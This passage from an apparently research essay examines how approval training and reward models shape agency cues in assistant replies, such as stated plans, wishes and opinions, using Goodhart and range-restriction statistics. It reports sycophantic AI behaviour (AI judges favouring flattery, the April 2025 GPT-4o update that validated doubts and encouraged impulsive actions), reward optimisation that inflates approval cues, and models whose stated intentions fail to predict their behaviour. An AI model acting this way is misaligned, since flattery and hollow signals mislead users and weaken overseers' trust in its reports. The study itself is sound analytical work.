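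They also had annotators compare a model's ordinary replies with those of a version trained to sound less human. The annotators preferred the less human version for 40% of the prompts and the ordinary one for 36%, which is not a statistically significant difference. Some liked the ordinary replies because they were friendly. Others found the less human replies more to the point, or objected to emotions they thought an AI could not have. One wrote, "I really don't like the AI implying that it's sorry."

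The outputs in these datasets sound more human than typical web text, the main material models learn from before any approval training. This is odd if raters prefer a less human-like tone. Cheng and colleagues attribute the human-like tone to the conversational setting and to the later stages of training, including imitating example dialogues and training on human feedback. Comparing the outputs with web pages can't separate these causes, because a reply to a question will sound more like speech than an encyclopedia article does, whether a person or a model wrote it.

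One of their results suggests that the feedback stage is not responsible for the human-like tone. As a baseline, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 500 preference pairs chosen at random, without regard to tone, and its replies became less human-like. We would expect this if raters mildly dislike the tone and the model learned it earlier, by imitating dialogues in which an assistant speaks in the first person. But the result comes from only one model and a small amount of training. Settling the question would require measuring tone on the same prompts after every stage. Laubrock did this for a different property, how well models judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and found that most of the change came at the imitation stage.

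Approval training may not fully explain why some cues are weak evidence of agency. An assistant may say "I want to get this right" mainly because its developers trained it on example dialogues containing similar sentences. Such sentences could be poor evidence of a goal as soon as the model learns to imitate them, before anyone has rated its outputs.

Tone is also only a rough measure of agency cues. In *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, Ayad and Mitra (2026) asked four models who was in the wrong in 690 invented everyday conflicts. GPT 4.1 Mini had the most human-like tone by Cheng and colleagues' measure, but used first-person pronouns in only 12% of its replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the least human-like tone but used them in 84%. It also gave an explicit verdict in about 65% of its replies, more often than the other three models. A preference against human-like tone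 could therefore shape training without reducing first-person statements or opinions. The study examined only the models' replies, so it doesn't show what raters would have rewarded.

*Dataset Featurization* (2025) provides more direct evidence on the first person. It reports a linear model of the preferences in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human choices between replies. Using a first-person perspective has a coefficient of −0.079, compared with +0.283 for educational content. This agrees with the result on tone. However, Cheng and colleagues say that most HH-RLHF prompts are unsafe requests, and people may want something different from an assistant when they ask for help with a task like adding up expenses.

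### When raters prefer a more human reply

Whether people prefer more or less human-like replies depends on what they are using the model for. Among the greetings in PRISM, preferred replies were 3% more human-like than the others, though the difference was not statistically significant. Cheng and colleagues also cite Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024), who found that people prefer more empathetic language when they want emotional support. The five preference datasets cover general-purpose assistants, so they are poor evidence about companion apps, where a model's expressed wishes and feelings may be much of the attraction.

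Raters also differ in which cues they prefer. *PRISM-X* (2026) cites an analysis by Movva and co-workers, who found that Reddit users prefer informal answers while PRISM participants prefer more formal ones. Training on these two sources could therefore push the same cue in opposite directions.

Developers use the RewardBench benchmark to test how well a reward model picks the better of two answers. In its Chat section, the answers marked as better are significantly more human-like in tone. A reply beginning "Sure, I can help with that!" can be marked as better than one that answers directly. Chat makes up a quarter of the benchmark's score, so a developer who chooses a reward model by its score may get one that favours this tone, even if most users don't. In one of the benchmark's mathematics sets, by contrast, the word "I" occurs in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the correct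 ones.

In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the responses they prefer, and released a different version to the public. Findeis and colleagues compared the two on the same prompts. The experimental version was more enthusiastic and used more personal pronouns in nearly every comparison, with strengths of 0.95 and 0.94 on a scale with a maximum of 1. If Meta tuned that version to win votes, it must have expected users to like these traits. But Findeis and colleagues did not establish why the versions differed. The experimental version was also much more verbose (0.97), so the extra pronouns may have come from its longer responses.

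### What raters believe about the system

Raters' views about agency could affect their ratings indirectly. A promise to check the data is more valuable to someone who thinks the assistant can keep it. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) used videos of a simulated self-driving car to test whether such beliefs change people's preferences.

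Standard models of human feedback assume that raters judge only the behaviour they see, or that they judge it as if the system would act optimally afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues propose that raters instead imagine what this particular system would do next. For example, a short road along a cliff is the better route only if the car can drive it without drifting.

Participants were randomly assigned to watch a video of the car driving well, a video of it crashing, or no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other. After exclusions, 138 people remained, 46 in each group. Those who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If one person were picked at random from each of these two groups, the chance that the person who saw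 the crash was the more cautious would be 31 percentage points higher than the chance that the other person was. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with the highest confidence.

The study is about a car's competence, and nobody asked the participants whether the car had goals. Still, it shows that what raters believe about a system can change which behaviour they reward. The same could happen with agency cues in text. A stated plan may lead a rater to think the assistant is capable, and so to give more credit for the plan. This is a conjecture, because no one in the study rated text. But the study does suggest that judging quality and judging agency are not completely separate.

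### The reward model as a second judge

Reward models can pass on raters' mistakes, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) shows that they also acquire preferences that people don't share.

One study examined five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user. For each feature, a language model rewrote 100 answers to contain more of it. These versions were then rewritten to remove the feature, so both answers in a pair had been rewritten and differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and four reward models scored it.

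On average, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with human preference and at +0.36 with a reward model's preference, so people mildly disliked these features while the reward model clearly rewarded them. Suppose a cue present in half of a model's outputs had these correlations with the scores. If people picked the best of 16 outputs, the cue would appear in about 39% of the winners, compared with about 80% if the reward model's scores decided the winner.

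The results behind these averages differ widely. The reward models disagreed with the majority of people in only about 15% of pairs on list formatting, but in more than half on vagueness and jargon.

The reward models' training data offers a partial explanation. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two contained it. Bharadwaj and colleagues think the reward models turned this slight imbalance into a strong preference. However, people liked jargon less in the rewritten pairs than in the training data, perhaps because it stood out when little else differed. Some of the gap may therefore come from a change in how people judged, since the reward models still reflect the older judgements.

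The five features did not include agency cues, but the result makes human preferences a weaker guide to what a model learns. Raters mildly dislike a human-like tone, but a reward model may not give it lower scores. If sentences like "I will first check the data" happen to be slightly more common in winning answers, a reward model could learn to favour them strongly.

Developers can reduce such a preference once they know of it. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on pairs of answers in which the one with the unwanted feature was labelled worse. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, though it rose slightly for sycophancy and list formatting. To do this for an agency cue, a developer would first have to suspect that the reward model favours it.

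### Language models as judges

Some developers replace human raters altogether. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the field, describes UltraFeedback, a dataset that uses AI-generated feedback as a cheaper and broader source of preferences than human raters. A model trained on such data learns to produce responses that another language model rates highly.

AI judges often favour the same traits as people, but more strongly. Findeis and colleagues analysed a dataset in which two groups of experts, two groups of non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged the same 10,000 pairs of answers. All five favoured verbose answers, the experts least (0.30 and 0.32) and GPT-4 Turbo most (0.38). The gap was much wider for sycophancy. The three AI judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose the sycophantic answer about 75 to 85% of the time, whereas people chose it about half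 the time. Praise for a user's question can suggest an interest in the user, although flattery is not one of the main agency cues. Training on AI judgments would make such praise more common than training on human judgments would.

Laubrock's lens-model study looks more closely at how such judges use cues. Laubrock asked six families of language models whether a person or an AI had written each of a set of German texts. He also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to test whether it contained information about authorship. He scored both the answers and the classifiers on a scale where zero is chance and negative values mean ranking the texts in the wrong order. For short chat messages, the classifiers' median score was 1.35. When the fully trained models were given the same plain prompt, their answers scored from −0.81 to 0.28.

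The models had valid cues available but mostly weighted them in the wrong direction. They tended to attribute messages with long words and more nouns to an AI, although in these messages the AI's style relied more on verbs than the students' did. G, which measures how closely a judge's weighting of the cues matches the best weighting, was between −0.49 and −0.61 in four of the trained models that Laubrock analysed and positive in a fifth. The average in Karelaia and Hogarth's human studies was 0.81.

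Training can also improve language models' judgment. When asked whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true, one model ranked false statements above true ones before its later training stages, but ranked them almost perfectly afterwards. In another experiment, training on about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts was enough to make a model good at recognizing AI authorship in newspaper articles (2.18) and textbook summaries (1.39). The same training made it worse than chance on chat messages (−0.58), because features that mark AI writing in the news can mark human writing in a chat.

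A developer could try to train a judge to reward real goal-directedness and ignore sentences that only sound purposeful. Laubrock's results suggest that a modest number of correct labels could help a lot, but only with texts in which the cues mean the same thing as in the labelled examples. Labels for goal-directedness would also be harder to get than labels for authorship. Somebody already knows who wrote each text, but somebody would have to check what the system did after each stated plan.

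### The likely direction for each agency cue

Applied to the cues that matter most in text, the evidence on quality ratings gives the following picture.

| Cue | Nearest evidence | Likely effect of selection |
|---|---|---|
| Stated plan | Chen and colleagues found that raters reward length and lists, and a plan often adds both | More common, as a by-product |
| Stated wish | First-person perspective has a small negative weight in *Dataset Featurization*, and Cheng and colleagues found human-like tone mildly dispreferred | Slightly rarer in factual tasks, possibly more common in emotional ones |
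| Opinion | Findeis and colleagues found that confident statements win more often | More confident wording; unclear for opinions on contested questions |
| Self-reflection | Findeis and colleagues found that admitting limitations loses slightly more often | Slightly rarer; nobody measured remarks such as "I rushed that last step" |
| Contingent response | None, since a rating of a single reply hardly shows whether the system adjusts | Unknown |

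Of the entries that give a direction, the one for stated plans is the least certain. Cheng and colleagues' annotators liked replies that got to the point, so a plan that only delays the answer may annoy people as much as a pleasantry does. Raters might favor plans in long tasks, where they help the reader follow the work, and mark them down in short ones.

Selection for approval may make self-reflection rarer, which is surprising because self-reflection was among the features that most often made a model seem conscious to readers. Apparently, a feature can make a system seem to have a mind without earning it high ratings, so selection for approval will not necessarily produce the most convincing appearance of agency.

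The rewriting method that Bharadwaj and colleagues used could replace most of these guesses with measurements. Researchers would take replies to requests like the one about expenses, write two versions of each at equal length, one with a stated plan and one without, and collect human preferences and reward scores. If the assistant could also carry out the plan, they could record whether it did, and so measure how often it follows through on the plans in the preferred replies.

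## Selection on a noisy cue: the regressional mechanism

If replies that announce a plan tend to score higher, users will see more announced plans than they otherwise would. This alone can make the announcement less informative, even if the model still produces plans exactly as before. The regressional mechanism requires only selection and an imperfect cue, and its effects follow from simple algebra.

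### How selection divides its gains

Think of a cue as something that varies in strength, such as how definite and thorough a stated plan is. Its strength is the sum of two parts:

cue = goal-directedness + noise

The noise is everything other than goal-directedness that makes a plan sound more or less definite, including randomness in how the model samples words. We assume that the noise is independent of goal-directedness and that both are normally distributed.

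If a reply's cue is one point above average, only some of that point reflects goal-directedness. The share is the covariance of the cue and goal-directedness, divided by the variance of the cue. Because the noise is independent, the covariance is just the variance of goal-directedness, and the variance of the cue is the sum of the two variances. So:

expected goal-directedness = its mean + (cue − mean cue) × Var(goal-directedness) / [Var(goal-directedness) + Var(noise)]

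*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the same formula for a reward score that equals true quality plus noise. The gain in score from selection comes from quality and noise in proportion to their variances. At least when extreme noise is rare, stronger selection therefore always raises true quality, but by less than it raises the score.

Suppose both variances are 1 and both means are 0. The share is then one half, and the cue correlates with goal-directedness at 0.71. Among the 1% of replies with the strongest cues, the mean cue is about 3.8 and mean goal-directedness is about 1.9. These replies are far more goal-directed than average, but a reader who took the cue at face value would expect about twice as much goal-directedness as they have.

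Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect for a different criterion, accuracy on tasks such as classifying questions and solving school math problems. Language models wrote four versions of their own instructions at a time, and the researchers picked the one with the best test score. With only 16 test items, the winner's real advantage over the average version was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the model and task.

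### Why the correlation falls

Selecting on the cue affects its correlation with goal-directedness but not the slope, which is how much expected goal-directedness rises with each extra point of the cue.

| Replies selected by cue | Mean cue | Mean goal-directedness | Slope | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Top 50% | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| Top 10% | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
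| Top 1% | 3.8 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

If two replies in the top 1% differ by one point on the cue, they still differ by half a point in goal-directedness on average. But few pairs differ that much on the cue, because its standard deviation has fallen from 1.41 to 0.44. The part of goal-directedness that the cue cannot predict varies as much as before, so it now outweighs the differences in the cue and the correlation is low.

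Psychologists who study entrance examinations call this range restriction. If r is the correlation among all cases and u is the cue's standard deviation after selection divided by its standard deviation before, the correlation among the selected cases is:

r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

For the top 1%, u is 0.31, which gives 0.30. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* (Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues, 2016) presents the formula in reverse, to estimate a test's validity among all applicants from data on those admitted. The formula assumes that the relation is linear and that the scatter around the line is the same everywhere.

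The effect is easy to find in real data. The textbook chapter *Direct Selection* gives an example using two American college admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT. Scores on the two tests correlate at 0.66, but the correlation is only 0.43 among people who scored above 1200 on the SAT.

A cue can also be either present or absent, like the bookkeepers' announcements in the first section's invented example. A check followed 80% of the messages that announced one and 20% of the others, a correlation of 0.6. Now suppose someone selects messages so that 90 out of 100 contain the announcement. A check still follows 80% of the messages with the announcement (72 of 90) and 20% of those without it (2 of 10), but the correlation falls to 0.41. If every selected message contains the announcement, a check still follows 80% of them, but the announcement no longer helps anyone tell one message from another.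 In the same example, a check followed only 50% of the AI model's announcements. Selecting messages by whether they contain the announcement could not have lowered the rate to 50%.

*Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance examination by how well it ranks the people it has admitted. A researcher who studied only highly rated replies could make the same mistake and conclude that stated plans had never been much evidence of agency. But for a reader who sees only those replies, the low correlation between stated plans and agency is accurate, because those are the replies the reader has to judge.

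### Selection on the whole reply

The table describes selection on the cue itself, but approval training selects on a reward score that depends on many other things as well. *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance* (Dunbar and Linn, 1991) compares the two kinds of selection. In one example, the first test correlates with job performance at 0.50, the second correlates with it at 0.45, and the two tests correlate with each other at 0.50. Among people in the top 5% on the first test, that test's correlation with performance falls to 0.21, while the second test's falls only to 0.30. The first test now looks like the weaker predictor because it was used for selection.

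An agency cue also keeps most of its validity if it has little influence on the score. Suppose goal-directedness affects the score only through the cue with a validity of 0.71. If that cue correlates with the score at 0.1, its validity among the top 1% of replies by score is still 0.71. Even at a correlation of 0.5, its validity falls only to 0.66. Raters' choices are mostly weakly associated with the features most similar to agency cues, so this mechanism alone probably does little to weaken any one cue. It could have a larger effect if a reward model has turned a slight human preference into a strong one.

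### Cues that compensate for one another

Selection can also change how cues relate to each other. Suppose a stated plan and a stated wish each equal goal-directedness plus independent noise, where goal-directedness and both noise terms have variance 1. Across all replies, the two cues correlate at 0.5 because both reflect goal-directedness. A reader who notices a definite plan can expect a strong wish too, and can take each as some confirmation of the other.

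Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007), in *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations*, calculated how the correlation between two such measures changes when people select on their total. Keeping the top half lowers the correlation from 0.50 to 0.05. Keeping the top 30% lowers it to −0.15, and for the top 1% the same formula gives −0.55. If the measures start out uncorrelated, their correlation in the top half is −0.47. A reply with a weak plan can reach a high total only if its wish is very strong, so the selected replies tend to have either a strong plan or a strong wish.

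Sackett and colleagues found a real case among 1,787 medical and dental students in Belgium, who had passed an admissions procedure that about 30% of applicants pass. The students' scores on a science test and a cognitive ability test, both parts of the admissions total, correlated at only 0.13. After correction for selection, the estimated correlation among all applicants was 0.46. Cognitive ability correlated slightly negatively with grades among the admitted students (−0.07), but positively after correction (0.16).

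In the example of the plan and the wish, selecting the top 1% of replies by the total of the two cues lowers each cue's correlation with goal-directedness from 0.71 to 0.19. The correlation for the two cues combined falls from 0.82 to 0.40. The selected replies are still more goal-directed on average than replies selected by one cue alone, at about 2.2 instead of 1.9. But a reader can no longer treat a strong plan as a reason to expect a strong wish. Brunswik's judges coped with weak cues by relying on several at once, and selection on the total makes that strategy less effective.

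### Whether this is Goodhart's law

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy*, argues that regressional Goodhart does not deserve its name. It discusses his example of choosing basketball players by height. The tallest person is unlikely to be the best player, because height is only one part of ability. But if average ability keeps rising with height across the whole range, height is as good a measure among very tall people as it was before. Everyone already knows that an imperfect measure gives imperfect results, so the reply favors reserving the term for failures beyond this unavoidable error. It mentions in passing that correlations usually fall under range restriction, but says Garrabrant probably did not mean this.

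In a comment on the post, Manheim referred its author to his paper with Garrabrant, in which they call the regressional kind the simplest and most fundamental Goodhart effect.

The critic's case is stronger because statisticians have long known about the problem and have a remedy. James Smith and Robert Winkler named it the optimizer's curse in 2006 and proposed a Bayesian correction, which replaces each estimate with the value one should expect given that estimate. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, mentions a 2007 paper that used the same kind of analysis. *Embedded Agency* says regressional Goodhart seems the easiest kind to beat, because a Bayesian estimate removes the predictable disappointment. Hu and Tang tested a correction of this kind on their models' new instructions. With 16 test items, the winners' average measured advantage differed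 from the real one by 5.0 percentage points before the correction and by at most 0.6 points after it.

The correction still doesn't restore the lost correlation. A reader who halves every cue in the top 1% will correctly expect an average goal-directedness of 1.9, but can't tell which of these replies are more goal-directed, because halving the cues doesn't change their order. The slope is intact, as the critic argues, but the correlation has fallen. Brunswik called this correlation validity, and it limits a judge's achievement. Regression therefore counts as a Goodhart effect for agency cues, though a mild one, because a reader who knows how noisy the cue is can still estimate the average correctly.

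It can be hard to know how noisy a cue is. *Embedded Agency* warns that Bayesian estimates are often impossible to compute in practice, and that they are trustworthy only if their assumptions allow for the truth. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that standard corrections can fail when estimates contain systematic as well as random errors. They simulated the assignment of refugees to cities so that no assignment could improve employment on average, yet a common evaluation method still reported gains of around 60%. If raters or reward models consistently overvalue confident wording, a correction designed for random noise would not remove that bias.

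### When the mechanism applies to approval training

Best-of-n selection comes closest to the model because it only picks from replies that the assistant would have written anyway. Suppose an assistant drafts 100 replies to the request about expenses, and only some reflect careful work towards a correct total. If the reply with the strongest stated plan always won, and both variances were 1, the plan would have a validity of about 0.39 among the winners from many such requests.

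The winners would also be more goal-directed than the average draft, but only because the drafts already differed in how goal-directed they were. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) show a similar dependence for answer quality, which they measured with a large reward model. In their experiments, optimization behaved much like using noisy preferences to choose among random draws from a normal distribution. In their theory, the maximum gain is proportional to the spread of true quality among the possible responses.

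When candidates hardly differ on the criterion, selection acts almost entirely on noise. *Optimizer's curse* quotes Smith and Winkler's example of three options that are all worth zero. If each estimate has a standard error of 1, the highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, and all of it is error. Hu and Tang prove that repeated selection can even make a system steadily worse. This happens when all the proposed changes are equally harmful, each round uses fresh test items, and the rule accepts whatever scores better than the current version. Every accepted change still appears to be an improvement.

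A single assistant's replies might differ little in goal-directedness. If the variance of goal-directedness is 0.05 instead of 1, with the noise unchanged, the cue's validity is only 0.22 before any selection. Among the top 1%, the mean cue is 2.7 and mean goal-directedness is 0.13. The cue is nearly useless among these replies, mainly because it was already poor before selection. Everitt and colleagues' goal-directedness scores are averages over many attempts, so they don't measure how much goal-directedness varies between one model's replies to the same request.

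Reinforcement learning fits the model only in part, because changing the assistant's weights can also change what leads to a stated plan.

### How to recognize the mechanism and what to do about it

To test whether regression explains a loss of validity, researchers would need to measure goal-directedness in replies from before and after selection. If regression explains it, replies with equally strong cues will be equally goal-directed on average before and after, and only the correlation will be lower. Applying the range-restriction formula in reverse should then recover the original correlation. Dunbar and Linn tried this on simulated data with a true correlation of 0.60. Selecting the top half by the predictor lowered it to 0.398, and the correction brought it back to 0.577. If the corrected correlation for a cue is still far below the original, something other than selection on that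 cue has weakened the cue.

The slope is reliable only if selection depends on goal-directedness solely through the cue researchers are examining. When raters also check the total, or respond to another agency cue, the slope for a single cue can fall too. In the plan-and-wish example, the slope for the plan alone drops from 0.5 to 0.15 among the top 1% by total. It stays the same only in an analysis that includes both cues.

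A reader's simplest remedy is to discount the cue. *SAGE* (2026), which applies such a correction to automatic prompt improvement, explains how large the discount should be. The noisier a measurement is, the further it should be moved toward the average, from hardly at all for a precise measurement to almost all the way for a very noisy one.

To tell the selected replies apart, a reader needs another cue, preferably one that raters didn't see and whose noise has a different source. For example, the reader could watch what the assistant does when half the column turns out to be blank. If this cue is as noisy as the plan was before selection, using both cues raises the correlation with goal-directedness from 0.30 to 0.63 among the 1% of replies with the highest-rated plans.

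## Cues pushed outside their familiar range: the extremal mechanism

The extremal mechanism changes how much expected goal-directedness rises with each extra point on the cue, because selection has moved replies into a range where nobody had observed the relation. Under the regressional mechanism that slope stays the same, so a reader who knows it can keep using it.

### A rule that was only locally accurate

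Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms of this failure. In one, which they call model insufficiency, the same relation holds everywhere, but people have learned a simplified version of it from a limited range. A straight line can fit well within that range because the terms that make the relation curve are still small. Selection then moves cases outside the range, where those terms matter.

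Let c measure how strongly a reply displays purpose, starting from 0 for no display at all, and suppose that

expected goal-directedness = c − c²/6

The squared term is tiny when the cue is near zero, so someone who has seen only weak displays of the cue will conclude that goal-directedness rises one-for-one with it.

| Cue level c | Straight-line rule | True expected value | Slope at that level |
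|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.285 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | −1 |

At c = 6 the rule predicts 6, but such replies are on average no more goal-directed than replies with no display of purpose. Above 3, a stronger display indicates less goal-directedness. If replies were spread evenly from 0 to 6, the correlation between the cue and goal-directedness would be zero, even though the cue would still determine how goal-directed a reply is on average.

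Studying ordinary cases more carefully would hardly help. If individual replies scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of one point, telling the curve from a straight line takes about 26,000 replies between 0 and 1. *Embedded Agency* likewise warns that a proxy may show no sign of breaking down while optimization is weak.

### A change of regime

In the second form, the relation changes at a boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed and height, which are related differently above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Even a perfect description of the wind below that boundary can't be used to predict the wind above it.

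Agency cues most obviously leave their familiar range when they appear in machine text instead of human speech. This change is not in itself a Goodhart effect, because models learn to write like people before anyone rates their outputs. The extremal mechanism covers only the further change caused by selecting outputs for human approval.

Selection may move a cue only slightly. If a cue correlates with the score at 0.1, picking the highest-scoring of 100 candidates raises the cue by about 0.25 standard deviations. Reinforcement learning can move the cue further, because each round starts from a model that earlier rounds have changed.

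### When one cue is stronger than in any person

Listening closely is tiring and takes time people could spend on other things, so an hour of close attention is some evidence that a person cares about the outcome. An assistant can respond as attentively to the hundredth message as to the first. If it is always maximally attentive, the cue doesn't vary and has no validity within that assistant's conversations. Statements of purpose could also lose their validity when repeated constantly. A bookkeeper who says once that she wants the total to be right probably does, but if she said it in every sentence, she might be avoiding the work.

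Expressed opinions are similarly unreliable cues when a system agrees with everything. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) cites earlier research which found that AI systems agree with users far more than people do. In the Reddit discussions it analyses, one user described testing ChatGPT with deliberately weak business ideas, all of which it supported. The user was testing whether praise indicated a good idea, not whether the system had goals. But "The second method is better" is also poor evidence of a preference if the system would have endorsed whichever method the user favoured.

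Some of the cues AI models display are becoming stronger. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour, such as simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest in the user. Scores rose by about 0.95 points a year on a scale from 1 to 10. Kirk and colleagues did not score people on the same scale, so the trend does not show whether models have passed the human range. It also does not show how much of the rise comes from approval training.

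### Combinations that people never show

A combination of cues can be unfamiliar even if each cue is at an ordinary level. Suppose that, among people, the vividness of stated wishes and persistence in pursuing them are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.8. About one person in 15 is at least 1.5 standard deviations above average in vividness, and the same share is at least that far below average in persistence. But only about one person in a million is three or more standard deviations higher in vividness than in persistence. An assistant that states vivid wishes and drops them when the conversation ends could easily have a gap that large.

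Readers are likely to misjudge such an assistant because they substitute one cue for another. Brunswik observed that judges do this when they lack a cue. The habit normally serves them well, but it is safe only while the cues go together. Adelman, Dhami and Kaufmann (2025), in *Vicarious Mediation and Vicarious Functioning*, repeat Hammond's example of pigeons, which navigate by magnetic lines of force when clouds hide the sun. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, describe a judge who must decide on bail without information about the defendant's community ties. The judge may consider the defendant's age instead, if he or she believes that age is related to those ties.

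Someone reading a single reply can't see whether the assistant will pursue the same aim tomorrow, so they judge its persistence by how vividly it expresses a wish. Suppose that among people, persistence has a validity of 0.7, vividness has a correlation of 0.8 with persistence, and wishes are related to goal-directedness only through persistence. The wish then has a validity of 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. A reader who relies on wishes does only slightly worse than one who can observe persistence, and has little reason to stop. If vividness and persistence are unrelated in an assistant's replies, the validity of the wish falls to zero.

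In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 language models what they intended to do in specific tasks, then gave them the tasks either in the same conversation or in a new one. On a task that measured whether a model gave way to other people's opinions, stated intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.47 in the same conversation, about as well as people's intentions predict what they do. In a new conversation, the correlation was −0.07. The models' statements were fairly consistent between the two settings (0.59), but their behaviour was not (−0.02). A person who hears the same intention twice would normally expect consistent behaviour, and that expectation would have been wrong here.

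The result differed by task and model. On an honesty task, which tested how reliably models judged their own confidence, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation across all the tasks. The criterion was behaviour in a particular task, only one part of goal-directedness. The study did not compare models before and after approval training, so it shows that the unfamiliar combination exists but not what produced it.

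*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six models before and after the later stages of training, but did not separate approval training from instruction tuning. After these stages, the models' answers varied 40% less on a standard personality questionnaire and 45% less on a questionnaire about self-regulation, which covers self-control and goal-directed behaviour. The correlations between traits also became more like those found in people. But in tests of 12 trained models, only about 24% of the associations between self-reported traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of these, 52% went in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50% by chance.

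Agreement among cues is therefore informative only if the cues agree because they all depend on the criterion. A reader may find that an assistant's statements about itself are consistent and still learn very little about how it will behave.

Comparing different models gives a similar result. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) found that models described themselves very consistently, but their descriptions correlated at only 0.09 on average with people's ratings of their behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but raters found it slightly more guarded than average. One explanation is that models' descriptions of themselves mostly reflect general knowledge of how AI systems behave, as *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports.

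Readers' impressions of new combinations are also hard to predict. Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, describes an experiment in which ten adults ranked 189 schematic faces. The face that combined all the most intelligent-looking features came only 25th for apparent intelligence. The experiment measured impressions, not real intelligence, but it suggests that we may not be able to predict how readers will respond to a combination of agency cues from how they respond to each one alone.

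### Whether raters resist extreme displays

If raters dislike extreme displays, they will score them lower, and training should stop before the model produces them. The best evidence for this comes from an experiment by Kirk and colleagues. They identified a pattern of internal activity in Llama-3.1-70B that corresponds to relationship-seeking, and made five versions of the model by adding or subtracting that pattern in different amounts, from −1 to +1. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks.

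Participants found the version at +0.5 the most engaging, and their ratings fell at +1. This peak in approval fits the mild dislike of human-like tone in preference data. But Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 is at about +0.28, so training for appeal could make a typical model considerably more relationship-seeking before users objected. Training for helpfulness might have little effect either way, since participants rated relationship-seeking versions no more helpful than relationship-avoiding ones.

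People may also dislike a display but still believe it. After the four weeks, participants whose version had been more relationship-seeking believed more strongly that AI really is conscious, with no sign of the reversal seen in how much they liked it. Kirk and colleagues asked about consciousness, not about whether the system had goals. But if beliefs about agency work similarly, a display could be strong enough to annoy people and still convince them.

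Approval also doesn't have to peak where validity does. In the curved example, if raters liked displays best at c = 4, training would concentrate replies around that level. The slope there is already −0.33, so among these replies, those with the strongest displays would be less goal-directed than the rest.

Raters may also object too late to affect training. In the first conversation, participants rated relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually train on preferences from single interactions, when the appeal is greatest.

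In studies of sycophancy, people showed little resistance to it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it had understood them best. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also reports that people clearly preferred unconditional validation. Some people may not notice sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), half of the 24 participants saw no difference between a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one.

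Noshin and colleagues studied posts and comments from July to December 2025 and found many users irritated by replies that opened with "Perfect" or "Fantastic" when they only wanted an answer. Others, especially people who were isolated or distressed, wanted the affirmation. Because the researchers searched for posts about sycophancy, their sample is weak evidence of how common either reaction is.

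These studies all concern displays that users can see in a conversation. Raters who judge one conversation can't tell that a wish expressed in it will have no effect on the next. Their dislike can therefore limit how strong a single cue becomes, but it protects much less against unfamiliar combinations of cues.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-known case of a developer withdrawing an excessive display. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

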